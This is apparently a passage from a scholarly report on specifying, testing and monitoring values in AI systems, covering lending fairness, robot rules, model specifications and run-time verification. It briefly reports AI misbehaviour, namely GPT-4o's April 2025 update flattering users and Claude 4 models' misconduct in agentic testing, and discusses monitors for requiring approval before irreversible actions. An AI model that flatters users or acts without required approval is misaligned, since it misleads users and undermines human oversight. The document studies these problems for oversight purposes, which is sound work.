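A norm is only useful for observation if a machine can verify it quickly and with little computation at any moment. Some norms that are easy to build into a system are hard to check. For example, a neural network trained on several years of a bank's decisions will tend to decide new cases as the bank decided similar old ones, but this does not prove that it never deviates from those earlier decisions by more than a given percentage. Aler Tubella and colleagues consider it very inefficient to compare each decision with all earlier ones. The computation is less of an obstacle than they suggest, since 10,000 decisions make about 50 million pairs, which a computer can handle. Agreeing on what makes two customers similar is harder.

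Aler Tubella and colleagues proposed this approach but did not build a Glass-Box or try one on real loans. They left developing a formal language for the requirements to later work.

### Two readings of fairness that cannot both hold

A hierarchy can include several interpretations of fairness, but simple arithmetic shows that a bank cannot satisfy them all. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 80 of them would repay in group A but 50 in group B. Suppose the bank can also predict perfectly who will repay.

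Fairness can mean that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to, which is called equal opportunity. It can also mean that the bank approves the same share of each group, which is called demographic or statistical parity. If the bank follows its predictions, it achieves equal opportunity and approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B. To achieve parity with the same total number of loans, it has to approve 65% of each.

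| | Follow the predictions: A | Follow the predictions: B | Approve 65% of each: A | Approve 65% of each: B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 80 | 50 | 65 | 65 |
| Good payers refused | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Defaulters accepted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Share of good payers approved | 100% | 100% | 81% | 100% |
| Share of approved people who repay | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77% |

The bank would still make mistakes at a different common rate. At 50% it refuses 30 good payers in group A, and at 80% it accepts 30 defaulters in group B. Choosing a rate in between changes who bears the mistakes, but the two kinds still add up to 30, the difference between the groups' repayment figures.

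*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) argues against parity in general because it forbids even a perfect predictor, which can "hardly be considered discriminatory" when it reports what actually happens. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) confirms that a perfect predictor violates parity whenever the groups repay at different rates. Real banks do not have a perfect predictor, and they face a further conflict. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) considers three properties that people may want from a score. Of the people who score 70%, 70 in 100 should repay, in either group. Good payers should have the same average score in both groups, and so should defaulters. The paper proves that when the groups repay at different rates, only a perfect predictor can have all three properties.

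The argument for equal opportunity is not conclusive, because it assumes that the repayment figures don't themselves result from unfairness. If lenders used to charge group B higher interest, more of its members will have defaulted for that reason, and a perfect predictor would reproduce that unfairness. Someone who believes this happened has a reason to prefer parity, or a requirement between the two. However, the 15 defaulters who get loans under parity may lose their homes. Van de Poel adds that fairness metrics ignore procedural justice and recognition. For example, an applicant may care whether she can contest a refusal, which the table doesn't measure.

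The specification therefore has to record which reading the bank chose, who chose it and why. An entry might state that the credit committee chose equal opportunity over parity on 4 March because it did not want to lend to people who would default. It might also record that a consumer representative objected, citing past lending to group B. The entry could then require that the shares of good payers approved in the two groups differ by at most five percentage points. An auditor could later test statistically whether the bank had kept within that limit, and an applicant could challenge the committee's reason for its choice.

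The entry should also record that the bank cannot directly count the good payers it turned away, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can count approvals, so parity is much easier to observe than equal opportunity. A bank that chooses requirements because they are easy to check may end up with parity without having decided that it is fairer.

### Rules with exceptions

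Requirements stated as percentages suit a lender that makes thousands of similar decisions, but a robot in somebody's home needs instructions for particular situations. In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) developed a method for writing these instructions as SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they are based on. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that such rules govern how a system responds to circumstances and do not change its overall goals.

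Townsend and colleagues take a robot that helps a person get dressed. Users, carers, lawyers, engineers and others first choose the principles that matter, such as autonomy and privacy. They find a stand-in for each principle that the robot can act on (following instructions can stand in for autonomy) and connect it to something the robot can do. From this they write a simple rule, then look for other principles it might harm, identify the conflicts and add exceptions. Each exception can cause new trouble, so they repeat the search. One finished rule, in slightly shortened form, goes like this:

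When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them,

- unless the user is undressed, in which case the robot leaves them closed and explains why,
- unless the user is highly distressed, in which case the robot opens them after all.

When more than one exception applies, the last one takes precedence. Without exceptions, the rule serves autonomy. The exception for undress protects privacy but reduces autonomy, and the exception for distress gives up that privacy to prevent psychological harm to the user. Townsend and colleagues note these gains and losses beside each exception. A daughter who thinks it wrong to expose her undressed and distressed mother to the street can point to the clause and ask why the stakeholders ranked distress above privacy.

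Even the word "unless" needs to be defined carefully. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) reports that in earlier formal versions of these rules, it meant an inclusive "or". "The robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" is then true if the robot opens them, if the user is undressed, or both, so the sentence would permit the robot to open them while she is undressed. Only the words "in which case the robot leaves them closed" forbid this.

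Software can check rules for conflicts once they are written in a formal language. A language model can help with the translation, though it can introduce errors. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a care robot with one rule for fires and one for falls. When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. When it finds the user on the floor, it must call within four minutes if she assents, and must not call during those four minutes if she doesn't. If it finds her on the floor at noon, she refuses help, and the alarm sounds at 12:01, the rules conflict because the fire rule requires a call by 12:03 and the fall rule forbids one until 12:04.

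Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the clash, but it also weakens the user's refusal in every fall, because after a minute the robot can call against her wishes even if there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would weaken her refusal less. The software can find the contradiction, but choosing how to repair it again means choosing between values.

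A different check, which considers all the rules together, showed that the fall rule was too restrictive. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would treat her silence as a refusal and leave her on the floor. The repaired rule bans the call only if she is responsive and does not assent. The robot must then determine whether she is responsive, which it might do by asking "Are you okay?" and using a trained model to detect a reply. Applying the rule therefore depends on learned perception even though its wording is now exact, as is also true of "undressed" and "highly distressed" in the curtain rule. If the model misjudges the user's state, the robot can do the wrong thing while following its rule.

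### Oversight of a drone that nobody can contact

Ilse Verdiesen, who studies accountability for autonomous weapons, found with others that people supervise these weapons before and after deployment, but that no oversight mechanism operates while the weapons are in use. Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021) later proposed the Glass-Box to fill this gap in *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*.

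Verdiesen and colleagues use the example of an unarmed military surveillance drone that flies without any contact with its operator. The drone must stay within its area of operation, keep out of a restricted zone and avoid an area with a threat of electronic warfare. Before the flight, the planners check the map, the weather and these limits, and obtain approval. Afterwards, somebody compares the route with the norms and records any violation in the debrief report, which a forum can use to question those responsible. The researchers simulated the procedure with a Petri net, a model in which tokens move between states as events occur. The procedure's main addition to the original method is that norms also apply to the people around the machine.

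Verdiesen and colleagues call their model a toy example and a first attempt. They took the norms from existing rules of the Dutch Ministry of Defence and did not ask anyone about values, so they tested the observation stage but left out most of the interpretation. The norms are also unusually easy to check, because the drone's position can be compared with a map. A norm about sparing civilians would require a judgement about who was on the ground. They also assume no contact with the drone during the flight, so their version does not fill the gap they set out to fill. If the drone were armed, the report would arrive after the strike, too late to save anyone, though it could help establish who must answer for the strike.

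### Whether contested values can be specified at all

Kroll doubts that engineers can turn values into checkable requirements. Because values are abstract and disputed, he thinks they are hard to define and hard to specify as concretely as engineering requires. Engineers usually fix a rule, build to it and verify the result, which works for a bridge that must carry a known weight. Kroll argues that this method is inadequate where rules are very complex, contested or in need of interpretation, as when someone must decide whether consent was "informed" or whether copying was fair use, and that these are the areas where people most want AI. Following a checklist may also fail to achieve its purpose, as many organisations certified for good security practice have still suffered data breaches. Kroll would rely more on judging a system's behaviour afterwards, case by case.

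Much of this is true, and the people who write requirements concede it. Townsend and colleagues do not think rules about privacy capture everything privacy involves, and they do not expect any list of exceptions to be complete. They would stop adding exceptions when another round no longer increases anyone's confidence in the rule. So a claim that one thing "counts as" another is always open to refutation. A bank may meet every requirement in its file and still treat an applicant unfairly.

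Disagreement about a value is a weaker reason for leaving it unspecified, at least for a system that is going into use anyway. Whatever cut-off the bank sets, its model will approve some share of group A and some share of group B. If the bank leaves "fairness" undefined because people disagree about it, the training data and the cut-off determine those shares, and no one has to defend the result. When a statute contains a vague word, a judge eventually interprets it in public and gives reasons, and a higher court can overrule her. The model, by contrast, applies an unstated definition to every applicant from the first day, with no reasons given. If the bank writes its definition down, critics can at least dispute it.

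People can also sometimes agree on a requirement without agreeing on the value behind it. Van de Poel describes this using the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus. A bank and a consumer group might both want a person to review every refusal, the bank because it fears lawsuits and the group because it thinks applicants deserve a hearing. Such agreement isn't possible when different readings of a value lead to different decisions, as parity and equal opportunity do.

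Writing down one interpretation of a value may also give it more authority than it deserves. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect marginalised groups and future generations. Values also change after the specification is finished. When Google released Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera, people nearby felt that it invaded their privacy even when it was not recording. Checking Glass against even a carefully written requirement about recorded data would have revealed no violation.

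## What a specification can promise about a trained system

No line of code in a trained model implements a written requirement, so only testing can show whether the model meets it. The next round of training changes the model's weights, so a later test of the same requirement may give a different result.

### Intended, embodied and realised values

In 2014 van de Poel and Kroes proposed a test for whether a value belongs to an object itself, and not just to the people who make or use it. An object embodies a value if it promotes that value because its designers made it to do so. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, discusses their example of a sea dike, which embodies safety because engineers build it to protect people from flooding and it does protect them. A bread knife can kill someone, but it does not embody killing because nobody designed it for that. A badly designed pacemaker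 also fails the test, because its makers wanted it to improve patients' lives but it does not.

The intended value is the one the designers aim for. The embodied value is the one the design supports when used properly, because they designed it to. The realised value is the one that results in practice. Suppose the bank intends equal opportunity, so that good payers in groups A and B have the same chance of a loan. Its model embodies equal opportunity if, when loan officers follow their instructions, the two chances are nearly equal because the team trained and selected the model for this. If officers then overrule approvals for people in group B, the realised value is different, although the model has not changed.

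Van de Poel objects to comparing intentions directly with results, although that would be simpler, because good intentions can produce a bad system and bad results may come from misuse or bad luck. One fatal crash, for example, does not prove that a self-driving car has an unsafe design. Results also arrive too late for a regulator who must decide whether the bank may release its model.

The condition about purpose is a problem when a harm is regular but unintended. A recommender system may keep steering people towards falsehoods although its designers only wanted to serve customers. By van de Poel's test, it does not embody untruth. He answers that once such harm recurs, the designers have a duty to redesign the system, and if they leave it unchanged, it fails to embody truth. It therefore matters when a company learned of the harm, which its records may show. But a company could then benefit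 from not looking for harm, so a forum should also ask when the company could have known.

### How learning can undo a design

Unlike a dike, which stays roughly as its engineers left it, a system that learns may change until it no longer supports a value under normal conditions. Van de Poel calls such a value "disembodied".

Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, imagine a tax department that trains a neural network to select tax returns for inspection. To avoid bias, the department removes ethnicity from the inputs, and then postcodes, because they can stand in for ethnicity. It must also ensure that the training data are representative and that the network does not copy the prejudices of the civil servants whose decisions it learns from. Even then, the network can become biased, especially if it keeps learning from the frauds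 that inspections uncover.

Suppose 10,000 taxi drivers and 10,000 plumbers file returns, and 5% of each group cheat. Early on, inspectors examine 900 taxi drivers and 100 plumbers, and they catch 45 and 5 cheats. If the network treats every uninspected return as honest, it learns that cheating is nine times as common among taxi drivers. It then selects more taxi drivers for inspection, the inspectors catch more cheats among them, and the new data seem to confirm the pattern. If most of the taxi drivers belong to one ethnic minority, the department now discriminates against that minority, even though it never recorded anyone's ethnicity.

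Umbrello and van de Poel call such bias emergent because it arises from the learning and nobody intended or foresaw it. They also call it opaque because a person who inspects the network may not be able to see it. The department could still detect the bias by inspecting a random sample of returns, and would soon find that plumbers cheat just as often. But it has to look at the network's behaviour, since studying the design will not reveal the problem.

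They propose three changes to Value Sensitive Design. The first is to adopt seven principles from the literature on "AI for social good" as norms in the values hierarchy. For example, designers should state requirements that a test could refute, and release a system in small steps. The second is to separate the values a system should promote, which designers turn into goals to meet as far as possible, from those it must respect, which they turn into limits. For the tax department, recovering unpaid tax would be a goal and freedom from bias a limit, so the department could not justify more discrimination by pointing to more revenue. The third is to extend the method over the system's whole life, so that the team keeps checking how the system affects values and redesigns it when necessary.

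The last change matters most for a learning system. A rule against proxies might not have helped the taxi drivers, because occupation looks like a relevant fact about a taxpayer. Continuous redesign creates extra work for an investigator, who has to find out which requirements and weights were in use on the day of the harm. Umbrello and van de Poel tried their version only on paper, by applying it to an existing German Covid-19 app.

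The tax network learns while it is in use, but the weights of many commercial models stay fixed until the company releases an update. An update can still remove a value, but it does so on a particular date, in a version that somebody approved.

### Rival accounts and what an auditor should examine

Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, objects that if an object's values depend on its designers' intentions, they are "epistemically opaque", because outsiders cannot observe intentions. Design documents help, but Tollon explains that they do not settle the matter when two engineers make physically identical objects for different purposes. Klenk also objects that nobody can change the designers' intentions afterwards, so on this account an object could lose its original value but never acquire a new one.

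Van de Poel can answer the complaint about change because he counts later redesign as design, even when only the plan for using the object changes. The complaint about opacity is weaker when a dated specification exists. Identical objects with different histories are common in AI. For example, one vendor may sell the same model to a bank and to an advertiser. A forum can still hold the vendor and the bank each to what it recorded, without deciding whose intention is the real one.

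Klenk would look instead at affordances, the actions that an object makes more likely in given circumstances. Tollon adds that affordances vary in strength, from encouraging an action to almost requiring it. When pension schemes in the United Kingdom enrolled workers automatically and let them opt out, participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37 percentage points. An auditor who took this view would watch the loan officers at work. Suppose the bank's screen preselects "refuse" for every low score and requires a written reason for lending. The officers' right to overrule the model then has little practical effect, even if the file provides for human review. The auditor could measure this by removing the preselection in some branches and counting how often officers overrule the model there.

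Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue that nobody can embed a value in code. In their view, people attribute values to a system because of its effects, which code, people and institutions produce together. They draw on the idea of co-production from science and technology studies, which holds that technology and society shape each other. In one of their examples, a social network showed a deliberately gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and engineering to fewer women than men. Advertisers of consumer goods compete hard to reach young women, so showing them any advertisement costs more. A system that minimised cost therefore reached fewer of them, even though an auditor reading only its code would have found no rule about gender.

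This is a good reason to include prices, staff and affected people in an audit, and to repeat the audit when any of these change, but not to give up on embodied values. Van de Poel already counts people and institutions as parts of an AI system, and notes that changing some of the parts may be enough to give an existing system a new value. Johnson and Verdicchio also observe that Israelis may credit the Iron Dome missile defence system with protecting lives while others see it as an instrument of domination. A forum facing this kind of disagreement still needs a standard to judge by, and a written specification at least records what the maker committed to doing.

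### Four sources of divergence

Intended, embodied and realised values can differ, and the repair depends on which of them differ. If the embodied value falls short of the intended one, the fault lies in how the makers built or trained the system. If the system embodies the intended value but a different one is realised, the fault may lie in how people use it. If the intended value is realised and people are harmed anyway, the makers intended the wrong value, or one that was once right and no longer is.

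| Source of the divergence | Sign | Example at the bank | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The specification was wrong | The system meets its requirements under proper use and has done harm from the start | The file limits the gap in approvals but omits interest rates, and group B pays more for the same loan | Revise the specification, then retrain |
| Training failed to meet the specification | The system breaks a requirement under proper use | The model approves 90% of good payers in group A and 78% in group B, and the limit is five points | Withdraw or retrain the model and keep the specification |
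| Someone used the system outside its purpose | The system passes its tests but serves another task | A branch uses mortgage scores to choose tenants for the bank's flats | Restrict the use, or redesign and retest for it |
| The world or people's values changed | The same weights used to give acceptable results | Freelance work spreads, and income patterns no longer predict default | Collect new data, review the requirements and retrain |

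A wrong specification is the hardest of these to notice, because comparing the trace with the specification shows no mismatch. The requirements fail to serve the value they were meant to serve, and it usually takes a complaint from someone affected to reveal this. The Covid-19 apps show how close a wrong specification can be to misuse. Critics of the German app pointed out that employers might require their staff to use it, which would be misuse because the government had promised that it would be voluntary. Dutch scientists warned that such an app could make people feel safe and keep less distance from others. This could happen even if people used the app exactly as instructed, so the fault would lie in the specification.

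Misuse also stops being an excuse once a company knows about it and lets it continue. If the bank learns that half its branches use the score to choose tenants and does nothing, it has in effect accepted a new purpose and should test the model for it. Companies have an interest in blaming their users, or changes in the world that nobody is responsible for. Dated test results from before release are the best protection against this, because they show whether the 12-point gap already existed on the first day.

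"Training" has to include settings and other choices around the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in January 2026 the company unintentionally reduced the time GPT-5.2 spent reasoning at its "extended" setting. The company restored the setting on 4 February. The fault was in the configuration, so its engineers had no reason to retrain the model.

When a system fails because of its training, further training may fix only the failures that someone has noticed. Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models for misaligned behaviour during training and found several problems, including misconduct when the models worked as agents. It concluded that its safety training had to improve, but at first it did not know what had caused the failures or which changes would help beyond the scenarios it had found. A company in that position should test its retrained model on new scenarios as well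 as the old ones.

### Models that pass the same tests and behave differently

A model can meet every tested requirement and still have learned the wrong rule. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification. They trained the same kind of model several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The models scored about equally on data held back from training but performed differently under new conditions, such as when given eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data.

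Suppose the bank tests two models on 10,000 past loans. One counts irregular deposits against an applicant, and the other counts low balances. In all but 100 of the loans, the two signs occurred together or not at all, so the models make the same decision in 9,900 cases and their accuracy cannot differ by more than one percentage point. A few years later, 3,000 of 10,000 new applicants are freelancers with irregular deposits and healthy balances, and the models disagree about nearly a third of the applicants. Requiring 90% accuracy on past loans gave the bank no reason to prefer either model, so the one it got depended on the random seed.

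"Specification" has a narrower meaning here than usual and covers only what the training data and tests settle. A bank can have many written requirements and still run an underspecified training process if few of them affect the data or the tests. If one requirement was that irregular income must not count against anyone, the model that penalizes irregular deposits violates it. If no requirement covered irregular income, the specification was incomplete. In either case, the bank could have tested both models on made-up records of freelancers with healthy balances if someone had thought to include that group.

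### Written specifications for language models

A mortgage model does one task, but people ask language models for almost anything, so some developers publish long documents about how their models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company uses its Model Spec to train models towards intended behaviour, evaluate them against it and debate what it should be. OpenAI released the first version in 2024 and revises it often. The revision of 18 August 2026 clarified, among other things, how an assistant should handle false premises.

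The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Since September 2025 the levels, from highest to lowest, have been root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override root-level rules in a conversation, but a user can override a guideline about tone just by writing in a different style. Safety rules prevail over a user's request for help with a bomb, while a request for a humorous insult prevails over the default rule against abuse. The Model Spec also includes worked examples, and it lists considerations for cases where no single rule is enough.

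Anthropic calls the equivalent document for its Claude models a constitution. In 2026 it replaced an earlier list of principles with a new constitution, which explains the reasons for its guidance and relies heavily on the model's judgement, with a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude, whereas OpenAI describes people as the main audience of the Model Spec. A model that uses judgement may handle unforeseen situations better than one that follows rules, but an auditor will find it easier to show that a model broke a rule than that it judged badly.

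Both documents influence a model through training and do not run as programs. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then learns from the rewritten answers. A model also compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and a second model learns from these comparisons to score answers for further training. To train Claude's character, Anthropic has used a variant in which Claude writes messages relevant to a trait such as curiosity, produces several replies to each and ranks them by how well they fit the trait. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" trains a model to recall and reason about relevant parts of the specification before it answers. In all of these methods, the text influences which examples and scores shape the weights, and the weights then produce the behaviour.

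OpenAI gives four reasons why its models do not fully match its specification. Training may lag behind a revision, may accidentally teach something contrary to the specification, and cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then fail in new situations, the problem D'Amour and colleagues described.

The lag is partly deliberate, since OpenAI usually aims the text at behaviour up to three months ahead. The company argues that a public target lets people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". But when the target is set in the future, a mismatch may also mean that OpenAI has not yet trained the model to meet it. A user who complains about a reply cannot rule this out, because the public does not know which version of the text OpenAI used to train a given model. OpenAI could fix this by publishing, with each model, the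 version it was trained on and the clauses it does not yet expect the model to follow.

### How closely models follow the text

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against three published sets of rules. The researchers took 46 statements from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 23 from Sparrow, an earlier research project at Google's DeepMind. A language model wrote prompts to test each statement, and the researchers kept 20 per statement, or 2,360 in all. Another model then judged whether each reply complied. The main measure uses a developer's own model as the judge, because the researchers reason that a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's rules in its own judgement.

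Anthropic's models complied in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. Averaging over judges from all three companies made little difference. These rates are hard to compare because the three sets of rules differ in difficulty and Google's came from an older project. The researchers also chose prompts to draw out both good and bad replies, so ordinary users may see violations less often than these figures suggest.

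The wording of OpenAI's specification caused some low scores. Under the specification, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, but also give only generic advice with a disclaimer. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them down for being too specific, although CPR might have saved the person. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the wording needed to be fixed. Retraining the models to raise this score might have made them less useful in an emergency.

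A specification can also change while the model stays the same. GPT-4.1 did well on a rule that refusals should be short and not preachy. In September 2025 OpenAI replaced that style of refusal with what it calls safe completion, which is meant to be more helpful and more open about the limits. A curt refusal that complied in the spring might therefore no longer comply in the autumn.

OpenAI later published its own test in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), using 596 prompts that covered 225 clauses. In one prompt, a developer instructs the model to always answer with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. Only a reply with one haiku complies, because developers rank above users. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

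| Model | Replies that complied |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is substantial, though some of it comes from judging old models by rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. The two-point difference between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking is about 12 prompts and may be chance. The prompts are simple everyday requests that don't cover images or agentic work, and each counts equally, whether it tests a clause about bombs or one about tone. Because of this equal weighting, Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously. They also gave the grader a short note with each prompt on what would count as compliance, because grades based on the specification alone were less accurate.

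These studies matter because a specification is of little use to the public without evidence that models follow it. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* warns that developers could respond to public criticism by editing the specification without changing the model. Testing with more prompts will not reveal every failure either, because some appear only across the full range of real use, as Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*.

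### Contradictions in the text

A model cannot follow a specification that makes incompatible demands. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*) looked for such problems by writing scenarios in which values conflict and checking where leading models disagreed. Disagreement can point to an unclear passage, but it can also come from differences in training. The method also misses contradictions that all the models resolve in the same way.

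In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) checked the text of the August 2026 Model Spec for contradictions. They broke it into 405 rules, grouped related rules of equal authority, and had a language model search each group. To report a contradiction, the model had to describe a situation in which two rules apply, show that no reply satisfies both, and show that no exception or example elsewhere resolves the conflict. It reported 13 contradictions, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them.

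In one of the five, a developer asks for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" that will go straight into another program. One rule requires the assistant to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. In another, a country's law requires the assistant to omit something and forbids it to mention the omission. The Model Spec requires the assistant to obey applicable law and also to tell the user about anything it omits for legal reasons.

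The case about flattery is less clear. A user describes conduct that endangers her child and writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One passage permits the assistant to be polite to avoid worsening worries about self-image, and another tells it not to flatter. Xie and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but it should not qualify under their own definition, because an assistant that declines to reassure her breaks neither rule. It is still a defect for anyone judging a reassuring reply, since one passage allows the reply and the other forbids it.

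Five is few for 405 rules, but the search compared only pairs of rules within the same group, so it cannot show that the rest are consistent. Xie and colleagues reported all five to OpenAI, which began discussing them internally. Until OpenAI changes the text, retraining cannot fix the genuine contradictions, because any reply breaks one rule or the other.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing what they told it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Ahmed and colleagues note that the behaviour contradicted OpenAI's own specification, and that the company blamed how it had weighted feedback signals.

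By elimination, this divergence came from training. OpenAI had already instructed its models in writing not to flatter users, so the flattery was clearly unintended and the specification was not the source. Misuse does not explain it either, since people were holding ordinary conversations. Neither the world nor people's values had changed much in a few days, and the previous version had behaved better. In an account published that May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. People often like being flattered, so a model that learns from their approval may learn to flatter.

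OpenAI's update had changed the embodied value, while the intended value had stayed the same. OpenAI therefore restored the earlier version, kept the rule against flattery, and began correcting the training.

The written rule did not prevent the release because none of the checks that a new version had to pass tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to its other evaluations and to a trial in which users seemed to like the new version. That trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured users' approval, which the new reward had trained the model to win.

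Some failures still have to be caught in use. On 6 June 2025 OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but the company's automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

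## What a run-time monitor can decide

A monitor can catch a fault that testing missed, as OpenAI's did with the o4-mini update. But a monitor cannot decide some requirements, however long it runs, and deciding others would take more data than a bank will ever have. Specification writers can often avoid the problem, because a small change of wording may turn a requirement that no monitor can decide into one that a simple program can.

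In 1995 Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather proposed "requirements monitoring", in which engineers insert code into a running system to find out whether, and how far, it meets its requirements. They had in mind long-lived business software, whose setting could change without the designers noticing that their assumptions about it no longer held. Monitoring would warn the designers that people were using the software in conditions it was not designed for.

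Run-time verification made this idea precise with formal logic, much of it borrowed from model checking. Model checking examines every possible run of a model of the system, whereas a run-time monitor examines only the run that happens. The monitor therefore gives no assurance about other runs, but Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart point out in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* that it works even when nobody has a model of the system. That suits trained networks, whose inputs, outputs and actions are much easier to record than their weights are to analyse.

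### One rule and five events

Suppose the bank lets software pay out mortgage loans, and nobody can recall a payment. The specification contains the rule "no irreversible action without earlier approval". Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, can express this rule. It adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". G p means p holds at every event from now on. F p means p holds now or at some later event. X p means p holds at the next event. The formula p U q, read "p until q", means q happens now or later and p holds at every event before it.

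The rule then becomes (not pay) U approve. Bauer and colleagues use a formula of the same form for a known problem in C++ programs, which can start parallel tasks before fully setting up the resources those tasks share.

The monitor for this formula has three states. It starts in "undecided". An approval moves it to "satisfied", a payment before any approval moves it to "violated", and any other event leaves it where it is. It never leaves "satisfied" or "violated", so an officer who approves a payment after the fact cannot repair the violation.

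| Event | No payment until an approval | A new approval before every payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The software opens the file | Undecided | Undecided |
| 2. The software asks for approval | Undecided | Undecided |
| 3. An officer approves | Satisfied | Undecided |
| 4. The software pays out the loan | Satisfied | Undecided |
| 5. The software pays out the loan again | Satisfied | Violated |

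The formula allows the double payment because one approval covers every later payment. The bank presumably wanted the stricter rule in the right-hand column, where each payment uses up the approval before it. The stricter formula needs one more clause, which bans further payments after each payment until a new approval arrives. The English sentence fits either formula, so someone at the bank has to choose. Running both formulas over a few short invented traces is an easy way to find out which one the bank meant.

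### What an unfinished trace can settle

Bauer and colleagues define the three verdicts by the possible continuations of the trace. A requirement is satisfied if every continuation would satisfy it, violated if none would, and undecided otherwise. With only two verdicts, the monitor would have to report the payment rule as true or false after the first event, when neither is correct.

A run-time monitor can refute a rule of the form "never X", such as a ban on using shopping records in the score, by finding one decision that used them. It can't confirm the rule, however many decisions comply, because the next one could still break it. A rule of the form "eventually Y" can be confirmed but not refuted. If the bank promises to answer a complaint eventually, its answer confirms the promise, but until then the monitor can't conclude that the promise was broken, because the answer could still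 come.

"A person eventually reviews every refusal" combines the two forms. No finite trace can refute it, because the bank could still carry out every outstanding review, and none can confirm it, because the bank could refuse somebody tomorrow and never review the case. Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace "ugly" if no further events could produce a verdict, and they call a requirement monitorable if it has no ugly traces. They tried to build monitors for 97 formulas from a published collection of software specifications. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single state and always output "undecided".

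Adding a deadline lets a monitor detect violations of the rule about reviews. If a person must review every refusal within ten working days, one late review is a violation. The care robot's rules about calling for help within two or four minutes already have this form. The logic assumes runs that never end, but a bank eventually closes each application file, and the monitor can then treat a missing review as a violation even without a deadline. For runs that do go on indefinitely, Bauer and colleagues have proposed a logic with four verdicts, which splits "undecided" into provisional verdicts for and against.

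A monitor may never reach a definite verdict on a monitorable requirement. The ban on shopping records is monitorable, yet a bank that always obeys it will never get any verdict but "undecided". A regulator should therefore not ask the bank to certify that the rule is satisfied. The bank can only report that the monitor covered, say, 40,000 decisions and found no violation. With a "never" rule, an endless run in which the monitor reports no violation is compliant, but this does not hold for every monitorable requirement. Bauer and colleagues construct one for which the monitor can stay undecided forever on both a compliant run and a non-compliant one.

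The size of the monitor is rarely an obstacle. For the 54 monitorable formulas in the collection, the number of states was about the same as the length of the formula, although in the worst case it grows doubly exponentially with that length.

### Approval rates in two groups

No single refusal can violate a requirement that two groups have similar chances of approval, so a monitor has to count decisions and estimate each group's chance. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, model a bank and its applicants as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current state. The monitor does not need to know the probabilities, but in the simpler version it must see every state, the probabilities must stay fixed, and every state must keep recurring. For approvals, this amounts to treating decisions about group A as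 tosses of one coin with an unknown bias, and decisions about group B as tosses of another.

After each decision, the monitor outputs an interval for the gap between the groups and a level of confidence. To turn the interval into a verdict, the bank needs a limit on the gap. If the limit is five percentage points, the requirement is violated when the whole interval lies beyond five points, met when it lies entirely within five points, and undecided when it straddles the limit. Unlike the verdicts of temporal logic, these verdicts can be wrong, and later data may reverse them.

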